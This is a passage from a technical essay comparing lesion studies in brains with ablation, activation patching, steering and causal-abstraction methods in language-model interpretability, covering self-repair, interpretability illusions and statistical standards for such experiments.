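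Neuroscientists call such reversals *paradoxical lesion effects*. In the best-known example, the Sprague effect, first described in cats, damage to the visual cortex impairs vision and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus of the midbrain, partly restores it. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. The game network shows that competition between two outputs is enough to produce such a reversal, with no learning or healing in between, though it can't show that the theory is true of cats.

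Testing every combination of lesions would have required testing 524,288 networks for the units and more than two quadrillion for the connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 random orders for each, which gave about 70,000 different combinations. Unit 0 ranked first among the units by Shapley value, and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. The connection from −4 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had changed nothing.

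The freezing explains the values of the two connections well, but the rank of unit 0 less well. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the unit's high value to its self-connection, but any lesion of the unit also removes the input that the self-connection restrains. The unit presumably matters for some other reason when other parts are also missing.

A Shapley value mostly describes heavily damaged networks, because when parts are added in random order, on average half of the others are still absent when a given part arrives. It is therefore good for exposing hidden dependence, as with A and B, but is a doubtful measure of what a unit contributes to normal play. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the ranking to decide where to look, then found the mechanism by recording activity and tracing the wiring. They don't claim that the ranking reveals what any unit computes.

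The researchers also calculated how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations among all the units' activity. Larger disturbances went with lower scores, which seemed to support the ranking from single lesions, so this measurement would not have warned them that the single lesions were misleading. The size of the disturbance had no relation to the Shapley values.

### Finding the responsible area in stroke patients

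Researchers studying patients can't choose which combinations of areas are damaged. The 2016 study used 148 people with strokes and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, giving 256 possible combinations of damaged and intact regions per hemisphere. The patients had only 77 of these patterns in the left hemisphere and 72 in the right, so a program trained on their data predicted the scores for the full set. Many of the scores used to calculate the Shapley values were therefore estimates for injuries that no patient in the study had.

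Strokes also tend to damage certain areas together, partly because they follow the blood vessels. If a task depends on one area and the same strokes usually damage its neighbour, patients with damage to the neighbour will do worse on the task on average, and the neighbour will look important.

Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, used a test with known answers to measure how badly this misleads researchers. They took the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, mapped onto 41 brain areas, and gave each patient an invented score. In the simplest version, the score depended only on how much of one area had survived. In others, it depended on two areas that were both needed, could substitute for each other or inhibited each other. They then used four standard methods to try to identify the responsible areas from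 the lesions and scores.

Two of the methods test one area at a time, either by correlating damage there with the score or by comparing patients with and without damage there. These methods falsely implicated several areas even when a single area determined the whole score, and accounting for lesion size did not solve the problem. The other two methods analyze all the areas jointly. One measures how much worse a program predicts the scores without information about a given area, and the other estimates Shapley values. Both were considerably more accurate.

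The comparison may have favoured the joint methods. The researchers trained each of these in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. If accuracy here means agreement with the known answer, a doctor could not do the same with real patients, because the answer would be unknown. An earlier comparison of 13 methods by Ivanova and colleagues found no clear advantage for joint methods. Still, these points do not easily explain why the simpler methods failed when only one area mattered.

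An experimenter can remove exactly the chosen parts of an artificial network, without damaging others at the same time. But the parts still interact, and this problem is especially confusing in language models.

### Apparent self-repair in language models

A component of a transformer can raise the next token's score directly, by adding something to the residual stream that counts towards that token, or indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. The direct contribution is called its *direct effect*. Removing the component should lower the token's score by at least the direct effect, and by more if later components depended on its output.

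In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the score often falls by much less than expected. They gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the expected loss. Some of this came from a later attention layer that supported the answer more strongly, and the rest from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

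Researchers had suspected that this *self-repair* comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random units so that a network learns to work without them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so McGrath and colleagues were left without an explanation for why a model would compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair, meaning how much the rest of the model compensates for the missing head, by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's score. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families,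 but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be absent on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another.

Perhaps 30% of this self-repair involved no other component. Before a model converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the stream 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.5 / 0.98, or about 14.8. The score falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has responded to the loss. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to small sets of feed-forward units, which differed from prompt to prompt, and concluded that self-repair probably has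 no single explanation.

### Backups and counterweights

The measurement described as "repair" can come from a part that starts working when the lesion happens, or from one that was already counteracting the lesioned part. In the table below, a core unit adds 5 to the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one. A counterweight subtracts 60% of what the core adds. A backup does nothing until the core's signal is gone, and then adds 3.

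| Core's signal | Total with a counterweight | Total with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Half | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both systems, removing the core's signal lowers performance by 2 points although its direct effect is 5, so both show a "self-repair" of 3. In the system with a counterweight, this 2-point loss accurately measures the core's net contribution to the intact system, but in the one with a backup, it leaves out most of what the core was doing. Researchers can tell the two systems apart with a half-strength lesion but not with a complete one.

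In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two units. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

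They then set the core to intermediate values. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves it as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. At each dose they measured how much some later part contributed to the correct verdict. The parts were mostly single units, along with some fixed directions in the outputs of layers and heads, and all had output weights that favour or suppress words connected with truth or falsehood. The contributions followed a straight line:

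$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the core. The counterweight in the table has an own contribution of 0 and a $\gamma$ of −3, so it contributes −3 in the intact model, 0 when the core is neutral, and +3 when the core has its partner's activation. In the last case, the counterweight supports the right verdict because the core supports the wrong one.

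Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, which makes them counterweights, and positive in 16, which means they pass on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses, then tested it on two new doses halfway between them. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the part's range of response. They would have been much further off for a part that stayed at its usual level until the signal disappeared, like the backup in the table.

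The weights also predicted the effects of lesions with modest success. Parts whose input weights aligned well with the core's output weights tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Someone who has only read the weights could therefore guess which parts will react most when the core is lesioned, but not whether they will oppose or reinforce it.

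The argument from straight lines has a gap, however, because the fitted points are averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a part switched on suddenly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could also look like a straight line.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream in runs without lesions. It uses the cosine between the two additions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine below −0.1.

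When they scaled one layer's addition up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost in proportion, both for individual tokens and on average. When they removed the addition entirely, the next layer often pushed in the direction of what was missing. This self-repair lies at one end of the same nearly linear relationship, which also includes the intact model. Their untested explanation is that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context.

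Opposition between neighbouring layers is absent from GPT-2, where earlier researchers had found self-repair, so it can't fully explain self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, seven of the ten single heads they could reach follow their law, all as counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues have made a good case that much of what looks like repair is the release of an existing opposition, but they have not shown that all of it is. Apart from the heads in GPT-2, their evidence comes from one task, read at one token, and from parts they selected for their connection with words for truth and falsehood. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond full reversal. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a real backup elsewhere that is inactive until the lesion. Nobody has tried graded doses on the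 later attention layer in Chinchilla that gave the Hydra effect its name.

### Zero, average and borrowed values

The dose scale also shows that "removing" a component means different things depending on what replaces its activation. Besides zero and the average, researchers often use the value from another input chosen at random, which they call *resampling*. For any imposed value $v$, the dose is

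$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the activations on the two paired inputs and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first.

If a unit has an activation of 4 on one statement and 0 on its partner, the midpoint is 2 and the difference is −4, so setting the unit to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1. This reverses the unit's signal about the verdict rather than removing it, because zero is the activation that goes with the opposite answer. On another pair, the same unit has activations of 10 and 6. The difference is still −4, but the midpoint is 8, so setting the unit to zero gives a dose of −4, which puts the unit far outside its range on the two statements.

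If these four activations were the whole data set, their average would be 5, and the possible lesions would compare as follows.

| Imposed value | Dose for the pair 4, 0 | Dose for the pair 10, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −4 |
| Average (5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Resampled (4, 0, 10 or 6) | 1, −1, 4 or 2 | −2, −4, 1 or −1 |
| Each pair's own midpoint (2 or 8) | 0 | 0 |

Substituting the average gives a mean dose of 0 across the two pairs, but the dose is not close to 0 in either pair. In the first pair, it strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. In the real models, Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing a core unit with its average could give a dose as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements was about equally likely to leave the core roughly unchanged or roughly reverse it. Some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and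 Nanda saw may therefore come from the lesion rather than from the model's response to it.

Another drawback of zeroing is that it can greatly change the size of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda compared the three kinds of lesion on heads in a small model, Pythia-160M. Resampling one head's output shrank the stream on 91% of the tokens where that head mattered most, replacing it with an average did so on 99%, and zeroing it did so on 100%. Zeroing another head, in the last attention layer, sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the final division by the stream's size could have caused this, since no other component came after the head.

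Averages and resampled values stay closer to what later components normally receive, but a resampled lesion must be repeated many times. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each lesion, and the results still differed widely between prompts.

Setting a unit's activation to the midpoint of its values on two inputs is the cleanest of these lesions for studying how the model distinguishes those inputs. It does not test what the unit does equally for both. For example, a unit with activations of 10 and 6 might be essential because it is always strongly active, and setting it to 8 would preserve that contribution. The dose scale also needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, which researchers can write for true and false statements but not easily for ordinary text. No kind of lesion is correct for every purpose, and a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing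 what value replaced the activation.

### Temporary and permanent lesions in animals

An experimenter can undo any lesion of an artificial network, and neuroscientists have worked hard to do something similar in animals. They can silence neurons for minutes or hours with a drug, or disturb them for a fraction of a second with light, and compare the same animal before, during and after. Temporary lesions also avoid the standard complaint about permanent damage, which was that the animal had time to learn another way of doing the task.

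Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that temporarily silencing part of a brain area can disrupt a skill that survives the area's permanent destruction. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), from the same laboratory, had found in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* that rats keep such a skill after their motor cortex is permanently destroyed. But when Otchy and colleagues silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with the drug muscimol, all five rats did badly. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as before. Activating the area with light also disrupted the skill.

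They found the same contradiction in zebra finches, whose brains are better suited to finding out why. A male finch sings one fixed song, timed by an area called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from another area, Nif. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif sang their normal songs when they resumed singing two days later. Five others sang within 20 minutes of having Nif silenced with the drug muscimol, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. Injections just above Nif had no such effect, so the drug probably hadn't caused the change by leaking into HVC.

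To see what happened in the two days of silence, Otchy and colleagues implanted electrodes that could destroy Nif on one side in an awake bird while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the lesion was nearly complete, activity in HVC dropped at once. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, but some of the songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third. A computer model suggested that this recovery could occur if each HVC neuron became easier to excite after losing its usual input, which would let the chain of activity that produces the song run to its end again.

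The temporary lesion therefore showed that HVC cannot work normally just after Nif is silenced. It would have been a mistake to conclude that Nif contains part of the song. Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in singing *permissive*, meaning that its activity lets another circuit do its job, rather than *instructive*, meaning that it supplies information the behaviour needs. In a news report by Reardon (2015), *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, who helped invent the technique of controlling neurons with light, said he was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects, because the brain works on several time scales.

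Permanent lesions don't settle such questions either. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal that recovers may never have needed the area, or another area may have taken over. Monkeys' eye movements are an example of such a takeover. According to *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, both the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus can trigger quick eye movements. Permanently losing either one causes only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones, as with parts A and B. For the finches, the better argument against a takeover is that HVC's own earlier pattern of activity returned and the song came back in its original form without practice.

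Even a full recovery of behaviour doesn't guarantee that the old mechanism is back. In another songbird experiment, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. This severely disrupted the song for 30 to 90 days. The song then returned almost unchanged, but some features of HVC activity stayed abnormal.

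These results change how to interpret lesions of artificial networks. Because its weights stay fixed, a lesioned network remains like a finch in the first minutes after losing Nif. Later units receive inputs that training didn't prepare them for, and they can't adjust. What researchers call self-repair happens within a single run and is a different process from the birds' slow recovery. A large effect may therefore mean that the lesioned part supplied information, or only that later parts relied on a certain level of input from it.

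Setting a unit to zero removes both its information and its usual level of activity, whereas setting it to its average removes only the information. If zeroing a unit ruins performance and averaging it does not, the unit's role on that task is probably permissive. An experimenter could also imitate the finches' recovery by adjusting the biases in a lesioned copy of the network until every remaining unit regained its normal average activity, without any training on the right answers. If performance returned, the lesion had probably upset the balance of the later units without removing information they needed.

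## Replacing and adjusting activity inside a network

Activation patching is less ambiguous than a lesion because it keeps the part active and changes its activity only where that activity differs between two inputs. Steering instead adds activity, as a stimulating electrode does. Both methods can produce effects that reveal little about the undisturbed network, and much of the research since 2023 has been about recognising these effects.

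### Copying one activation between two sentences

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate patching with the sentences "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". As with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the experimenter runs both sentences normally, then runs the Germany sentence again with one component's activation copied from the France run. If $g$ is the score for Paris minus the score for Berlin in a given run, a common summary of the patch's effect is

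$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{Germany}}}{g_{\text{France}} - g_{\text{Germany}}}$$

Suppose $g$ is 6 for France, −4 for Germany and 1 in the patched run. The patch has moved $g$ by 5 of a possible 10 points, a recovery of 50%.

Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and token position. The two sentences differ in one word, so before the first layer, only patching the activation at that word can affect the prediction. After the last layer, only patching the final position can, because the model predicts the next word from there. High recoveries in between show the route by which the country's identity reaches the end of the sentence. Patching every position of a layer at once always gives 100% recovery, because the later layers take no other input.

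Lesioning a component tests whether the model needs it, while patching tests whether it carries information about the country. The prediction for a patch is more specific, since the answer should become Paris rather than just any wrong answer. Suppose a component only signals that the next word should be a city. Zeroing it might ruin both answers, but patching it would change nothing because its activation is the same for both sentences. Patching therefore misses components that matter equally for both inputs. Patching also reverses a signal instead of removing it, which is a dose of −1 in the dose account of lesions.

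According to Millière and Buckner, under mainstream philosophical theories an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong about the feature. A recording can establish the first condition, and patching tests the second. Patching also bears on the third, since the patched activations are wrong about the prompt, although the experimenter introduced the error.

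### Adding a pattern, as an electrode adds current

To steer a model, a researcher replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen pattern and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The pattern is often a difference of averages. For example, one could subtract a model's average activation on unfavourable film reviews from its average on favourable ones, add the result while the model writes a new review, and see whether the review becomes more favourable.

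Millière and Buckner group such interventions with brain stimulation and optogenetics, in which light activates genetically modified neurons. Salzman's experiment is a close parallel, in which a weak current biased the direction of motion that monkeys reported. A stronger current removed the bias, and the strength of an intervention also matters in artificial networks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments on language models have multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15, which could take the activations well outside their natural range.

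The parallel is also inexact because an electrode excites whichever cells are close to its tip, while a researcher who steers a network chooses the number added to each unit. Patching is even less like electrical stimulation, since its equivalent in a monkey would be to record every relevant cell while the animal watched upward motion, then reproduce each cell's activity while it watched downward motion.

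Steering shows how a pattern of activity can change the model's output, but the model may use a different pattern when it reviews films without steering. A more positive review after steering is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism than a successful patch would be.

### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which researchers identify the components responsible for a behaviour and then manipulate them to improve the model. This relies on the assumption that the place where researchers find a behaviour or a fact is a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it did not hold.

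*Causal tracing* is a form of patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of the name lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then keeps the noise but restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Researchers found the largest average effects in the early and middle layers, so they designed ROME, an editing method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

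Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with large tracing effects. At the default layer for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

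This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with noise in it, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

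They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, because it shows where the model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, whereas an edit shows where new weights can change the answer. This defence of tracing is convincing, but it removes a common way of confirming its results. A successful edit at the suspected location is poor evidence that the fact was stored there if the same edit would have worked almost anywhere.

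### Swapping a variable in an algorithm and in a network

Patching a component shows that it carries information, but explaining a mechanism also requires specifying how the network uses that information. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer it in *Causal Abstraction* as protection against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings.

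The researcher writes down an algorithm and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables. The test uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base but gives one variable the value it has for the source, and notes the answer. In the network, the researcher does the same to the corresponding part. The result supports the algorithm if the answers agree. *Interchange accuracy* is the fraction of such swaps that agree:

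$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the proposed algorithm first computes $s = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Two networks do the task perfectly:

$$\text{Network 1: } h_1 = a + b,\quad h_2 = c,\quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

$$\text{Network 2: } h_1 = a + c,\quad h_2 = b,\quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

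The hypothesis that $h_1$ carries $s$ is true only of Network 1. Let the base input be 0, 0, 1 and the source input be 1, 1, 0. In the algorithm, replacing $s$ with its source value of 2 gives 2 + 1 = 3. Swapping $h_1$ also gives 3 in Network 1, but gives 1 + 0 = 1 in Network 2.

If every number is 0 or 1, there are eight possible inputs and 64 pairs of base and source.

| Pairs tested | Network 1 | Network 2 |
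|---|---|---|
| All 64 pairs | 64/64 (100%) | 24/64 (37.5%) |
| The 16 pairs in which base and source have the same $b$ and $c$ | 16/16 (100%) | 16/16 (100%) |

The false hypothesis scores 37.5% by coincidence, because the answers agree whenever $b - c$ is the same for both inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, it would score only 6.7%. An accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong account would score on the same task. The second row is more worrying, because a researcher who varied only $a$ would find perfect support for a false account. Testing every pair is usually impractical in a real network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), in which Méloux and colleagues found several valid algorithms for one network, notes that researchers estimate the accuracy from randomly sampled inputs.

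In a language model, a variable such as $s$ may be spread over many units. *Distributed alignment search* looks for a direction in the activations that carries it. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + d\,\bigl(d \cdot (h_s - h_b)\bigr)$$

The base then has the source's value along $d$ and keeps its own in every other direction. Training adjusts $d$ until the patched answers match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Mueller and colleagues tested ways of finding variables, and learned directions like these gave the best results. But training selects a direction because it produces the predicted answers, and researchers then count those same answers as evidence that the network uses the direction.

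### Directions that the network doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can transfer an answer perfectly without being part of the mechanism. In their small example, an input $x$ gives three units the activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. For every input, the output comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it would affect the output if it were active, but no input activates it.

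Suppose the base input is 0 and the source input is 1:

| What the patch copies from the source | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The third unit | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first and second units | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Only the direction halfway between the first and second units | ½, ½, 0 | 1 |

Replacing activity along the halfway direction adds half of the change in the first unit to the second, which activates the dormant connection. The output then exactly matches what the source would have produced, though neither unit normally contributes to the output.

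A similar pattern appeared in a real model performing indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Patching one learned direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the model's preference for the original name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the original paper with moving the field forward. Part of the disagreement is about which question the experiment should answer. The dormant connection in the small example is real and belongs in a description of everything the network could do, but not in an account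 of how the network normally turns $x$ into its output.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines a pattern common in published results, where patching a learned direction changes the output more than patching the entire activation that contains it. Researchers have taken such large effects as a sign that the direction isolates a concept especially well.

A two-unit example illustrates another explanation. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source, and the output is the sum of the two units. Patching both units raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction $d = (0.924, 0.383)$, which lies halfway between the change in activations and the direction that increases the output fastest, gives the state (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The extra effect comes from activating the second unit, which the change of input leaves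 at zero. Patching along the direction at right angles to $d$ contributes −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. Training that rewards larger effects will find directions like $d$.

They demonstrate this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with two film reviews that end "This movie is". One says the film was sweet and the reviewer cherished it, and the other replaces that adjective and verb with negative ones. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by about 10% of the difference between the reviews, while patching only a learned direction at the same place moved it by 86%. Holding all later attention patterns at their unpatched values removed 89% of the direction's effect, so the patch had worked mainly by making later layers attend more to the verb.

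Across six small models and 78 tasks, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to have the same effect as the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

The whole activation may have a smaller effect than the learned direction because it also contains something that works against the concept, which the learned direction rightly leaves out. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on sentence pairs that differ in grammatical number. The original pairs changed both the noun and its number (*senators* and *minister*). With pairs that changed only the number, the learned direction's effect exceeded the whole activation's by just as much. This rules out interference from the noun, but not from something else that always accompanies the plural.

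### States that the network never enters

The second unit in these examples takes a value that no input gives it. Grant and colleagues show that even ordinary patching has trouble avoiding states that no input produces. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first unit from one into the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. With enough patches, this happens for any shape of natural states except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods in real models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

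Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer's weights ignore a change, the change can't affect anything later. But a departure can also switch on a part that is silent for every natural input of the kind in question. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens when the experimenter steers with a difference of averages. Four numbers, $a$ to $d$, feed three units, and a positive total means class A:

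$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\; a + b - c - d)$$

Each class has two natural states. Subtracting the average of class B from the average of class A gives the steering pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | $a, b, c, d$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
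| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both B states into A, as the experimenter hoped. For the first state, however, the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which is never active for a natural member of either class. The experimenter can discover this by recording the three units, but not by looking at the output alone.

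The hidden change can also affect the network's answer later, when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, which depends on $u_3$ and on a signal from the context. A context signal of 0.8 doesn't change the answer for any natural state, but it changes the answer for the first steered state to C. An experimenter who tested the steering only without that signal would have thought it safe.

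One remedy is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural states of the intended class. Here this removes the activity in $u_3$, and the network no longer outputs A. But the corrected state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A states and doesn't occur naturally either. We may therefore learn as little about the mechanism from this failure as from the original success.

Another remedy is to penalise a learned direction during training if it moves activations far from natural examples with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, directions trained this way also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller departure isn't necessarily harmless, and they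 have no general method for distinguishing harmless departures from harmful ones. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from natural activity and repeat the interventions in different contexts.

### Mappings that do the computing themselves

Using a single direction to match an algorithm to a network is very restrictive. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks encode some information in more complicated ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

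The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible answer. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping does this computation, the match provides no information about how the network computes its answers.

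The experiments went further than the theorem, because the mappings also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family and an algorithm for indirect object identification that first determines the order of the names. With a small reversible neural network as the mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. A mapping limited to rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and otherwise its accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model represents the order of the names in a simple way, but they say they can't justify this formally. Even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

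The best reply to the paper's argument is its own finding that the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping learned from examples will work on new ones. High interchange accuracy is therefore much better evidence if it holds for new names and sentence forms and the same procedure fails on a network with random weights.

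### What a careful experiment includes

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same location. The whole activation is a fair reference because nobody trained it to have an effect. The experimenter patches it alone and together with one other part of the sentence, in case the network uses the two jointly, then divides the direction's effect by the larger of the two results. If the ratio is above 1, the excess shouldn't count as evidence about that location. If only the direction has an effect, the result is no evidence that the network uses the location at all. The experimenter also repeats the patch with attention patterns held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on redirected attention.

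The comparison takes at most five patched runs per pair of sentences at each location, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-unit example, the false direction moves the output by exactly as much as patching all three units does. The comparison would show that the direction is false only if the experimenter patched the first two units together, without the third.

One published direction for sentiment scored 109.8% at a place in the network where patching everything gives 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the direction from three random starting points, it scored 114.7% on average, with an uncertainty band from 85% to 137%. Because that band includes 100%, the published excess could have been due to chance.

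Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out statistical rules for experiments of this kind. A recovery or an interchange accuracy is an average over inputs and interventions, so the researcher should state in advance which ones the claim covers. To estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, it is enough to run

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

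randomly chosen tests. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, that is 738 tests. A researcher who measures all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small and reports the best one has had 144 chances to be lucky. Dividing the permitted error among the heads corrects for this and raises the number to 1,732 tests per head.

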